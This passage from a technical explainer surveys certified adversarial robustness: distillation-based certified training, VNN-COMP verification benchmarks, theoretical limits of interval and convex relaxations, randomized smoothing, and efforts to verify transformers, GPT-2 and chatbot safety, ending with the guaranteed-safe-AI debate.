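| MTL-IBP (CTBENCH) | No | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
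| AD-CERT | Yes | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

CC-Dist mainly raises standard accuracy, by one to three points. Its gain in certified accuracy is about one point at the smaller radii and within the noise at 8/255. AD-CERT gains 0.4 to 0.7 points in certified accuracy, but some of that may come from the difference in verifiers, since AD-CERT's developers used α,β-CROWN and CTBENCH used MN-BaB.

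The Belfast researchers also trained networks with both methods, using the same library and the same teacher. At 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.2 percent certified accuracy and CC-Dist reached 59.8 percent. But the researchers used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist's own paper reports more than 64 percent, so this comparison probably understates CC-Dist's accuracy.

The teacher supplies a way of representing images that is accurate and holds up under attack, rather than provability. At 2/255, De Palma's teacher classified 88 percent of the images correctly, but the verifier proved only 1.2 percent of the first 500 images robust, compared with 64.4 percent for the student. A teacher without adversarial training gave worse students. The student also has to be trained on attacked images itself. When the Belfast researchers removed the bounds and trained a student to imitate the teacher only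 on unperturbed images, its empirical accuracy at 2/255 was 31 percent, compared with 72 percent for the teacher.

It is unclear how much distillation adds to a well-tuned method. Kaulen and colleagues' search, which didn't include distillation, found a SABR network with 82.0 percent standard and 64.1 percent certified accuracy at 2/255, about the same as CC-Dist. On TinyImageNet, their MTL-IBP network had 30.7 percent certified accuracy, more than CC-Dist or AD-CERT, though a tuned version of either might do better still.

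## How large is the gap between certified and empirical robustness?

On a single network, certified accuracy is lower than empirical accuracy because some images withstand every attack but the verifier cannot prove them robust. Across networks, the best certified accuracy is far below the best empirical accuracy. Certified training also lowers standard accuracy, even compared with PGD training. These three gaps don't grow together as the perturbation radius increases.

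### Three gaps on one architecture

The fairest comparison uses the same architecture for every model. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports such results for the seven-layer convolutional network used in most work on certified training. The table compares PGD-trained teachers with the CC-Dist students that learned from them. Attacked accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, and ImageNet64 contains ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. All figures are percentages.

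| Dataset and radius | Teacher, standard | Student, standard | Teacher, attacked | Student, attacked | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 73.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2 | 55.2 | 41.6 | 36.4 | 35.1 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.2 | 43.9 | 34.2 | 32.3 | 27.6 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.3 | 28.6 | 25.3 | 18.4 | 14.1 |

The gap between attacked and certified accuracy is largest on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, at about six points, and smallest at 8/255, at just over one. But at 8/255 the student also loses 23 points of standard accuracy, compared with 7 at 2/255. A small gap is therefore little indication of how good a network is.

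The gap also depends on the training settings. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, the Belfast researchers gradually lowered the weight of the box loss in AD-CERT on TinyImageNet. Standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed. Someone who wants a network that withstands attacks would therefore choose a lower weight than someone who needs proofs of robustness.

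### Images that nobody can decide

Challenging Certified Training, a new benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026, shows how much the verifier's time limit matters. Konstantin Kaulen based it on six networks trained with MTL-IBP, three with wider layers than usual. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives the percentages that Ladner and colleagues report. The last column adds the proved and undecided percentages, which gives the highest robust accuracy the network could have.

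| Network | Standard | Proved robust | Undecided | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

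The 66.04 percent in the first row is higher than AD-CERT's 65.1 percent. The wide network in the second row has a certified accuracy almost six points lower, but the verifier timed out on some of its images without deciding whether they are robust. If most of these images are in fact robust, the wide network is better on every measure, so the results don't show which of the two networks is more robust.

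I guess that most of the undecided images are robust, based on the competition results. Kaulen picked ten images for each network: two that α,β-CROWN had decided within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took longer, and three on which it had timed out. On these 60 instances, α,β-CROWN found 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples in the competition. SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples only with a basic PGD attack, also found 11. If many undecided images had counterexamples, α,β-CROWN's longer search might have found more than the basic attack did. However, the sample is small, and a verifier with a time limit may also miss counterexamples that PGD misses.

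Running the verifier for longer is a slow way to settle the undecided cases. α,β-CROWN timed out after 1,000 seconds on each of 2,994 of the 60,000 images, spending more than 800 hours in total without determining whether the network was robust on them. Ladner and colleagues call complete verification a major bottleneck for the field, because better training has limited practical value if the guarantees can't be established in a reasonable time.

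### The best adversarially trained network

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack and ranks them by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. The top network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 comes from a 2024 paper on scaling laws for robustness, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. This network classifies 93.68 percent of unperturbed images correctly and 73.71 percent under attack. The certified network in the third row above reaches 57.19 percent on unperturbed images and 35.49 percent on robustness, so it trails by 36 and 38 points.

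The leader's 73.71 percent is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, so a better attack could lower it, whereas no attack can lower an accuracy established by a sound proof. MeanSparse, the next entry on the leaderboard, adds an operation to the leader's network. It scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that operation reduced its score to 73.10 percent.

Most of the 38 points have little to do with proofs. The leader is a very large residual network, WideResNet-94-16. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang (2023) gives 267 million parameters for WideResNet-70-16, which has the same width but fewer layers. The seven-layer network has about 17 million. The leader's developers also trained it on 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

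The PGD-trained teacher in the first table had neither advantage. Its accuracy under attack at 8/255 is 41.6 percent, 32 points below the leader and 6 points above the certified network. Most of the gap between the leader and the certified network therefore comes from size, data and better training recipes, and the rest comes from the need for proofs.

So far, certified training has not benefited from size in the same way. At 8/255, Kaulen's wide network has a slightly lower certified accuracy than the ordinary one, and even if all its undecided images were robust, that accuracy would rise by less than half a point. At 2/255, the wide network may be more robust, but α,β-CROWN can't prove it. A residual network with hundreds of millions of parameters would be much harder to verify against whole-image perturbations.

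### The cost in standard accuracy

PGD training lowers standard accuracy too. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones, because papers on defences rarely report the accuracy of an undefended network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 98 defended networks average 87.5 percent standard accuracy, and the ten most robust average 93.7 percent. The best ordinary network reaches 99.5 percent. Where possible, Bunzel also matched each defended network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, and found that the defended networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate.

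Certified training lowers standard accuracy much more at this radius than at 2/255. Kaulen's network here has a standard accuracy of 57.19 percent, which is 42 points below the best ordinary network and 21 below the PGD-trained teacher with the same seven layers. At 2/255, his network reaches 83.54 percent, which is 16 points below the best ordinary network but less than 5 below the corresponding teacher.

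This loss of accuracy occurs whether or not anyone attacks the network. A network certified at 8/255 misclassifies about 43% of ordinary test photographs. Even if its robustness proofs are strong, that error rate is too high for most applications.

### Small and large radii

The field has progressed very differently at the two CIFAR-10 radii. The next table gives the certified accuracy of ReLU networks and, for comparison, accuracy under attack at the larger radius. The first two figures for accuracy under attack come from Huang's comparison.

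| Measure | 2018 | Around 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, 2/255 | 50.0% (IBP) | 62.8% (SABR) | 66.0% (MTL-IBP) |
| Certified, 8/255 | 32.0% (IBP) | 35.1% (SABR) | 35.8% (AD-CERT) |
| Attacked, 8/255 | 44.0% (PGD training) | 61.1% | 73.7% |

At 8/255, accuracy under attack has risen by 30 points and certified accuracy by 4. New training losses account for little of that 4-point gain, since Mao and colleagues reached 35.3 percent certified accuracy in CTBENCH with carefully tuned IBP. At 2/255, their tuned IBP reached 56.0 percent, and later methods have added ten points. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers concentrate on the larger radii.

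SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.4 percent at 8/255 is one reason to think that 36 percent isn't a hard ceiling. SortNet doesn't use ReLUs, and by design none of its outputs can change by more than the largest change in any single input value. If no pixel changes by more than ε, each class's score moves by at most ε, so the lead of one class over another shrinks by at most 2ε. A lead of more than 2ε on the unperturbed image therefore proves that the prediction is robust, without any relaxation or search.

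*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* suggests on this basis that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at large radii. However, SortNet's design performs worse than AD-CERT in other settings. Its certified accuracy is 56.9 percent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 65.1 percent for AD-CERT, and 18.2 percent on TinyImageNet, compared with 28.2 percent.

### Can interval bounds be tight in principle?

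The gap could be inherent if networks that compute useful functions always had loose bounds. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that this isn't so, even for interval analysis. Take any continuous function f on a bounded, closed region of inputs and any error δ > 0. Then there is a ReLU network such that, for every box B in the region,

- the interval lower bound is within δ of the true minimum of f on B, and
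- the interval upper bound is within δ of the true maximum of f on B.

A box can also be a single point, so the network itself approximates f.

The proof cuts the graph of f into thin horizontal slices. A separate subnetwork for each slice outputs how much of the slice lies under the graph, from 0 up to the full thickness, and the sum of these outputs gives f. Suppose f ranges from 2 to 5 on some box. The slices well below 2 are full everywhere on the box, and those well above 5 are empty. A slice in between ranges from empty to full, and its subnetwork clips the output to that range, so interval analysis can't overestimate that range. Only the few slices near 2 and 5 can add error, and making the slices thinner reduces it.

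The theorem applies to the RobustBench leader because the differences between its class scores are continuous functions of the image. There must therefore be another network that gives nearly the same differences and has nearly exact interval bounds. Wherever the leader is robust by a clear margin, the simplest verifier could prove that the other network is robust too. So the need for proofs doesn't in itself force accuracy down to the level of today's certified networks.

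### What intervals can't do exactly

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification about those points that interval analysis can't prove. The paper also proves a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there are sets of points at distance 2 from each other that no such network can classify with interval-provable robustness at that radius. A perfectly robust classifier still exists, because the balls around the points don't overlap.

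This result is compatible with the earlier three-point theorem because the order of the choices is different. Baader and colleagues fix the permitted error first and then build a network to meet it. In the three-point theorem, the network is fixed first, and then a specification is chosen that is so demanding that the network's remaining error matters.

The absolute value |x| is a simple function that shows where exactness fails. Suppose a ReLU network computes |x| and its interval bounds are exact on every interval [−t, t]:

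1. The last layer adds several terms, and interval analysis adds their separate maxima. The result is exact only if all the terms reach their maxima at the same input.
2. |x| reaches its maximum at both −t and t, so every term must do so too. Each term therefore has the same value at −t as at t.
3. If t is small enough, the same reasoning applies to the neurons in the layer before, and so on back to the first layer.
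4. A first-layer neuron computes w·x + b. This has the same value at −t and t only if w = 0, but then the network ignores its input and can't compute |x|.

### What tighter relaxations add

The triangle relaxation gives the exact upper bound of 1 for |x| on [−1, 1]. When |x| is written as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), the upper lines of the two triangles are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1. Interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2.

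Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) studied such differences systematically in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* and showed that tighter relaxations can handle more functions of one variable exactly. But single-neuron relaxations all fail on some very simple functions of two or more variables, such as the maximum of two numbers.

The usual way to compute that maximum is

max(x1, x2) = x2 + max(0, x1 − x2)

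Let both inputs range over [0, 1]. The ReLU's input is then in [−1, 1], and its upper line is (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Adding x2 gives (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which can reach 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no network for the same function, whatever its size, makes single-neuron relaxations exact on every box. Max pooling computes this function throughout many image classifiers.

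Joint relaxations can give a tighter bound. Since x1 is at most 1, the ReLU's output is at most 1 − x2. A relaxation over x1 and x2, rather than only their difference, can include this inequality. Adding x2 to both sides gives the exact bound of 1.

Joint relaxations aren't exact on every network either, but *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* proves that adding a polynomial number of ReLUs can always make them exact without changing the network's function. Single-neuron relaxations can't always be made exact this way, as the example of the maximum shows.

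These impossibility results are weaker evidence for an inherent gap than they may seem. They concern exact bounds on every box, whereas a robustness proof only needs a positive lower bound on the correct class's lead. They also don't apply to branch and bound, which can split a problem until the relaxation is exact. None of them implies that certified accuracy at 8/255 must stay near 36 percent.

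### Why existence is not enough

The 2020 theorem does not provide a method for training such a network. Its construction places small bumps on a grid of inputs, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so even two positions per value would give 2^3072 grid points.

A smarter construction might need fewer neurons, but there are limits to how easily one can find it. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Zi Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2022) extended the theorem to many other activation functions. They also concluded that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient general construction exists, even if one starts with a network that is already robust.

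Training also differs from the theorem's construction, which starts with a known function f. Training has to use labelled examples to find a function that works on new images, and gradient descent has to reach weights that make the network both accurate and easy to bound. The experiments with DeepPoly and zonotopes showed that this can go badly even when the bounds are tight.

### Randomised smoothing

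Another approach, randomized smoothing, obtains guarantees for large networks without analysing their internal computations. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this new, smoothed classifier rather than to the original network.

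Suppose the network gives the most common answer with probability p, where p is more than ½. The smoothed classifier then keeps its answer for every change to the image with Euclidean (ℓ2) length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(c) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below c, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it.

The formula comes from working out the worst network consistent with p, meaning the one that loses its correct majority after the smallest change to the image. That network divides the inputs with a flat boundary and answers correctly on one side only. For the correct side to receive a share p of the noise, the boundary must be at distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the image. As an attacker moves the image towards the boundary, the share of correct answers falls, reaching ½ when the image gets there.

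Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1 percent chance of a wrong certificate. Estimating p from samples also limits the certified radius R. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, one can conclude only that p is at least about 0.99993, so R can't exceed about 3.8σ. A larger σ raises this limit, but the added noise makes the images harder to classify.

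The number of evaluations is the same for any network size or architecture. Cohen and colleagues could therefore certify a ResNet-50 on full-size ImageNet images, reaching 49 percent certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The ReLU networks in this section reach 14 percent on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, but the two figures aren't comparable because they cover different kinds of change to the image.

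An ℓ2 guarantee can be converted to an ℓ∞ guarantee because an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d, where d is the number of input values. The ImageNet photographs have 150,528 values, and the square root of that is 388. A guarantee at ℓ2 radius 0.5 thus covers all changes of up to 0.0013 per value, or about a third of one brightness step. On CIFAR-10, covering the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

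## Can these methods certify a language model?

Researchers have certified small text classifiers and some single-token predictions by GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Nobody has proved that a chatbot behaves safely in general. Today's chatbots are too large for the verifiers described so far. Someone would also first have to state precisely what "safely" means, and for which inputs.

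### Why attention is hard to bound

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Most language models are transformers, the same type of network as the vision transformers in VNN-COMP. Their characteristic operation is self-attention, which combines information from different tokens:

1. For each pair of tokens, the network computes a score. The score is the dot product of two vectors derived from the tokens, so it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.
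2. The softmax function turns one token's scores s1, s2, … into positive weights that add up to 1. The first weight is e^(s1) / (e^(s1) + e^(s2) + …).
3. The network multiplies vectors derived from the tokens by these weights and adds them up.

Boxes and zonotopes easily handle affine layers, which multiply uncertain values by fixed weights, but attention multiplies uncertain values by each other in its first and third steps. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) gives these dot products as an example of the complex operations that make transformers extremely difficult to verify.

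Suppose an attention layer multiplied x3 by x4 in the example network. Their zonotopes are e1 + e2 and e1 − e2, so the product is

(e1 + e2)(e1 − e2) = e1² − e2²

If e1 and e2 each lie between −1 and 1, the product (e1 + e2)(e1 − e2) does too. But a zonotope can't contain squares or products of noise symbols, so a verifier has to enclose them in a new symbol. It can quickly bound the product by multiplying the two radii. Each factor is at most 2 in size, so this gives [−4, 4]. It can also go through every pair of symbols, which is slower but gives the exact range here, because the e1·e2 terms cancel, e1² lies in [0, 1] and −e2² lies in [−1, 0]. With 10,000 symbols, there are about 50 million pairs for every product.

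Softmax raises a similar problem because each weight depends on all the scores. If two tokens have scores s1 = 1 + e1 and s2 = e1, with e1 in [−1, 1], the first token's weight is always 0.73, since only the difference between the scores matters. Box analysis bounds the scores separately, by [0, 2] and [−1, 1], so it allows any weight from 0.27 to 0.95. A zonotope analysis can first rewrite the weight as 1 / (1 + e^(s2 − s1)). The shared symbol e1 then cancels from s2 − s1, and the weight is exact.

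### DeepT

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021), from the SRI Lab, introduced DeepT, a verifier with abstract transformers for dot products and softmax. DeepT uses a new domain, the multi-norm zonotope. In an ordinary zonotope, each noise symbol varies independently between −1 and 1, which suits an ℓ∞ ball. A multi-norm zonotope can also limit several symbols jointly, such as e1² + e2² ≤ 1 for a Euclidean ball. DeepT therefore doesn't have to enclose the ball in a larger box first, and e1 + e2 stays within ±1.41 instead of ±2.

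The published code for *DeepT* covers classifiers of film and Yelp reviews, and its introductory example is a six-layer transformer. Running all the experiments requires a GPU with 24 GB of memory, while those that use only a faster version of DeepT need 11 GB.

Bonaert and colleagues considered two kinds of change to a review. In the first, the embeddings may move anywhere within a ball. DeepT certified average radii 28 times larger than the best earlier method could, but it is hard to say what such a radius means for a reader, because most points in the ball aren't the embedding of any word.

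The second kind of change is easier to interpret. An attacker may replace every word with a synonym. If a review has 20 words and each has five synonyms, there are 6^20 versions, about 3.7 quadrillion. DeepT encloses all the versions in one shape and analyses them together. Bonaert and colleagues report a high success rate on sequences for which checking the versions one by one would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. They say this was the first such certification of transformers on long sequences.

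Deleting or inserting a word is harder to handle than replacing one because it shifts the position of every later word, and a transformer uses positions as part of its input. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) introduced ARC-Tran, which handles these changes by tracking the positions. It applies to decoder-only transformers, the design most chatbots use, in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens. ARC-Tran also trains the networks it certifies, so its results don't show how well it would work on an existing chatbot.

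### Two benchmarks in VNN-COMP

The ViT benchmark consists of two vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat the patches like tokens. The α,β-CROWN team made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. They have two and three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and they classify 60 and 62 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. One network cuts the image into 4 patches and the other into 16, so each attention head compares at most a few hundred pairs of tokens, while an attention head in a language model compares up to a million for a 1,000-token prompt.

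The team also replaced layer normalisation, which most transformers use, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by the spread of the current values, which is uncertain during verification. Batch normalisation uses fixed numbers after training, so a verifier can treat it as another affine layer.

At a radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, with 100 seconds for each. The team had left out images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify and those on which an attack succeeded, so this isn't a certified accuracy. But it gives an idea of the scale at which verifying transformers is still hard for the leading tool.

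The other benchmark, safeNLP, uses text but does not involve verifying a transformer. According to its developers' description, which Ladner and colleagues include, a language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a vector, and a small network classifies the vector. The benchmark includes only the small network, which has 30 inputs, 128 ReLUs and 2 outputs, or about 4,000 parameters. One version recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, a question that EU legislation requires chatbots to answer truthfully. The other version deals with medical queries.

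For each sentence in the class of interest, the developers generated variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words and by having another language model write paraphrases. They then took the smallest box containing the vectors of all the variants. The property holds if the small network classifies every point in this box correctly.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. The counterexamples don't necessarily reveal sentences that the classifier would get wrong, because each is only a vector, and there may be no sentence that Sentence-BERT would turn into it. The proofs cover the variants that the developers generated, but a new paraphrase may have a vector outside the box. The proofs also don't cover Sentence-BERT itself, which is thousands of times larger than the network that was verified.

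### Certificates for GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to the whole of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The method checks whether the model's choice of the next token stays the same when the prompt's embeddings change slightly. It builds a zonotope from the derivatives of the model's output scores. Computing the derivatives of all 50,257 scores is intractable, so it computes them for only a limited number of scores.

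At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 54 percent of 50 samples with a safety multiplier of 1.5, but some certificates at that setting were unsound. Raising the multiplier to 2 lowered the share to 40 percent, and 450 checks on GPT-2 and a much smaller model, BERT-tiny, found no unsound certificates. That is encouraging, but choosing a multiplier because tests found no errors provides weaker assurance than the proofs behind DeepPoly, which rule out errors in advance.

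Each certificate also covers only one token. A 100-token reply would need 100 certificates, because changing one token changes the input for every token after it. If 40 percent of tokens could be certified, independently of each other, the chance of certifying ten in a row would be about 1 in 10,000. This is only a rough illustration, because real tokens aren't independent and some are much easier to predict than others.

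Other recent work stays closer to DeepZ. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes to certify fairness. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies language models with CORA, which replaces each nonlinear function with a linear one plus an interval for the error. Duong, Le and Nguyen, who work on NeuralSAT, are developing ZonoGPT (2026), a domain for large GPT models.

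GPT-2 is itself small by current standards. GPT-3, which came out in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many.

### Depth and memory

Each layer's analysis loosens the bounds a little, and the next layer starts from those looser bounds. If each layer made them 10 percent wider than necessary, they would be about 3 times as wide as necessary after 12 layers and about 14,000 times after 100. The real growth depends on the network and the relaxation, but the example shows why a method that works for a few layers can become useless for a deep model.

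One could try to build a network in which changes to the input can't grow much. A Lipschitz bound, for example, limits how far a layer's output can move when its input moves by a given distance. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that this doesn't suit language models, because the layers' limits multiply into a pessimistic limit for the whole network and also force attention to spread its weight more evenly. Many tasks need concentrated attention. To close a quotation correctly, for instance, a model has to pick out the one token that opened it.

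Memory is another problem. A zonotope stores a coefficient for every combination of a value and a noise symbol. For 1,000 tokens with 4,096 values each and 10,000 noise symbols, that makes 41 billion coefficients, which take up about 82 GB for a single layer at two bytes each. 10,000 symbols is a low estimate. If every value in every embedding may vary independently, the analysis starts with 4 million symbols, and the coefficients take up 34 TB before the first layer.

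A verifier can save memory by merging many symbols into one interval per neuron, as DiffAI's hybrid domain does. But the merged symbols can no longer cancel, and the examples with x3·x4 and softmax depend on cancellation. Branch and bound is not an easy solution either, because a softmax or a product of two uncertain values stays curved however often one splits it, whereas a ReLU becomes linear once split.

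### Training a provable language model

For image classifiers, the largest gains in provability came from training. Training a language model the same way would require a lot of extra computation. Even IBP, the form of certified training that needs the least computation, more than doubled the time per epoch on a small MNIST network. A similar ratio would more than double the computation for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text.

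A rich company could double the computation, so the loss of accuracy looks like the bigger problem. Certified training at 8/255 left image classifiers with a standard accuracy of about 57 percent, and nobody knows what the equivalent loss would be for a large language model. A developer could limit certified training to a shorter final stage, but that stage would have to tighten the bounds throughout the network without destroying what the model had learned.

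Changing the architecture may reduce performance less. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a model of about GPT-2's size that replaces the usual softmax and activation functions with simpler ones. The researchers then removed all 25 of its normalisation layers, which raised its prediction loss by only 0.0087 and made robustness proofs easier. This doesn't solve the problems of depth and memory, but it suggests that some features that hinder verification are dispensable.

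### What would one prove?

A specification consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. For an image classifier, a reasonable choice is all pictures nearly identical to a given one, with the condition that they all get the same label. There is no obvious choice of either for a chatbot.

On the input side, no radius in embedding space cleanly separates the changes to a text that should matter from those that shouldn't. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and "The patient isn't allergic to penicillin" differ by one word, but a medical assistant must treat them differently. It should treat a long paraphrase of the first sentence the same way as the original, even if the two share no words.

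A proof could instead cover all prompts up to a certain length, but with GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* notes that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every one. A verifier that analyses the weights can cover many prompts at once, but it needs a set with usable structure, such as all sentences that follow a certain pattern. Singh and colleagues distinguish local properties, which concern the neighbourhood of one input, from global ones, which don't. They write that global properties are difficult to formulate for text and images because a single token or pixel value has no clear meaning by itself.

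The condition on the output is even harder to define. Some conditions, such as "the answer is valid computer code" or "the answer contains no email address", can be defined exactly. But the same paragraph about a poison can help a doctor or a murderer, so whether an answer is harmless depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next.

A developer could use a second network to flag harmful answers, and then try to prove that it never flags any of the language model's answers. This gives a precise statement to prove, but if the second network misses a kind of harm, the proof could hold even though the model gives answers that cause it. Attackers would also have a fixed network to study.

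### Guarantees of other kinds

Several methods avoid some of these difficulties by guaranteeing less. *NLP Verification* (2024) lists randomised smoothing as one of the three main approaches to certifying text models, next to IBP and zonotopes. The Gaussian noise used for images makes little sense for words, but one can hide words at random instead. Suppose a classifier sees many copies of a text in which each word stays visible with probability q, and the final answer is the most common one. An attacker who replaces r words can't affect a copy in which all r are hidden, which happens with probability (1 − q)^r. If the most common answer has a share p of the votes, the attacker therefore can't change it as long as

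p − (1 − (1 − q)^r) > ½

With q = 0.1 and r = 3, a share of more than 77 percent is enough. The guarantee holds for a network of any size, but the classifier has to work with nine in ten words missing. A chatbot's answers also rarely match word for word, so there may be no majority answer to certify.

A statistical certificate is simpler. One picks a probability distribution over prompts, draws prompts from it and counts the failures. If 1,000 random prompts produce no failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. Gagandeep Singh, first author on the DeepPoly paper, now has a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign working on such certificates for language models. The certificates need no access to the weights, so they also work for commercial chatbots. But they apply only to prompts drawn from the chosen distribution, while an attacker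 looks for the rare prompts that cause failures. Even at a failure rate of 0.3 percent, a service that answers a million prompts a day could fail 3,000 times daily.

*BEAVER* (2025) computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a model's response to one prompt meets one precisely stated constraint. It builds a tree of possible responses, token by token, rather than sampling them. Suppose the finished responses in the tree that meet the constraint have a total probability of 0.55, those that break it have 0.05, and the unfinished ones have the remaining 0.40. The true probability is then between 0.55 and 0.95. BEAVER extends the most probable unfinished response by every possible next token and repeats the calculation, so the interval can only narrow.

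The paper proves that no verifier of the same kind can reach a given tolerance with fewer runs of the model. However, the tolerance applies to each unfinished response separately, so many improbable ones can still leave a wide interval. This is likely to happen with long, varied answers, while short ones in a fixed format should be much easier.

Interpretability research offers another route. Researchers who understand how a network solves a task may be able to prove, without checking every input, that it does so. Jason Gross and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) with very small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network. The main difficulty was that small errors with no recognisable structure added up, much as slack does in a verifier.

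*Towards Verifiable Transformers* does something similar in its modified model of GPT-2's size. The researchers extracted the part of the network, or circuit, that chooses the right closing quotation mark. A solver then checked, among other things, that the circuit behaves like the full model on this task. The proof covers a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The researchers could narrow this circuit down to three connections, but an exact circuit for the very similar task of choosing the right closing bracket needed all 144 attention heads. Tasks that look alike may therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to isolate, so it is risky to generalise from the easy one.

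One proposal, from the work on safeNLP, is to verify a small network and use it as a filter in front of a larger one. This is the most practical option with today's verifiers, since they can easily handle networks with a few thousand parameters. The guarantee covers only what the filter lets through for vectors in the verified boxes, not what the larger model does with inputs that pass.

Cryptographers can prove which model produced a response, even for very large models, but not that the response is correct or harmless. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. A user can thus detect whether someone has secretly substituted a cheaper model. Such a proof could complement verification, because a theorem about one set of weights is of no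 use to someone whose provider runs another.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want formal guarantees to be central to AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, sets out a programme with three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

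Under this programme, a language model could write a program, a plan or a small controller, and the verifier could check that output instead of proving theorems about the model's weights. Users could reject any output that failed the check. This avoids most of the obstacles above, because the model itself can be large and opaque. Supporters can also point out that AI is speeding up formal work, as the quick development of Vibecheck showed.

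Critics doubt the other two components. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof applies to a model of the world rather than the world itself. He also argues that the most worrying threats involve people, biology and societies, which nobody can model in enough detail. Supporters reply that a guarantee doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Engineers already rely on simplified models of aircraft and bridges, with safety margins for what the models leave out.

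The controller benchmarks in VNN-COMP are a small-scale test of this disagreement. In one, the task is to prove that a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. The controller has only six inputs, all physical quantities, so a property can cover a whole region of states rather than the neighbourhood of one example. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 properties. But the benchmark's developers represented the quadrotor's dynamics with a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations. The proofs are valid for that network, so anyone who wants to fly a real quadrotor has to judge separately how good the approximation is.

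Engineers can measure the error in their model of a quadrotor and add a margin, but there is no comparable model of what happens after a chatbot gives advice to millions of people. The programme therefore looks most promising for software with an exact specification and for AI systems with a narrow job and physical limits that engineers can write down. It is much less useful for open-ended conversation, because a faster verifier would not supply the missing definition of harm.

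## What did the SRI Lab do after neural network verification?

The lab turned to language models. On its website, it now describes its subject as trustworthy machine learning "with emphasis on large language models" and lists robustness certification as one of about ten topics.

### The publication record

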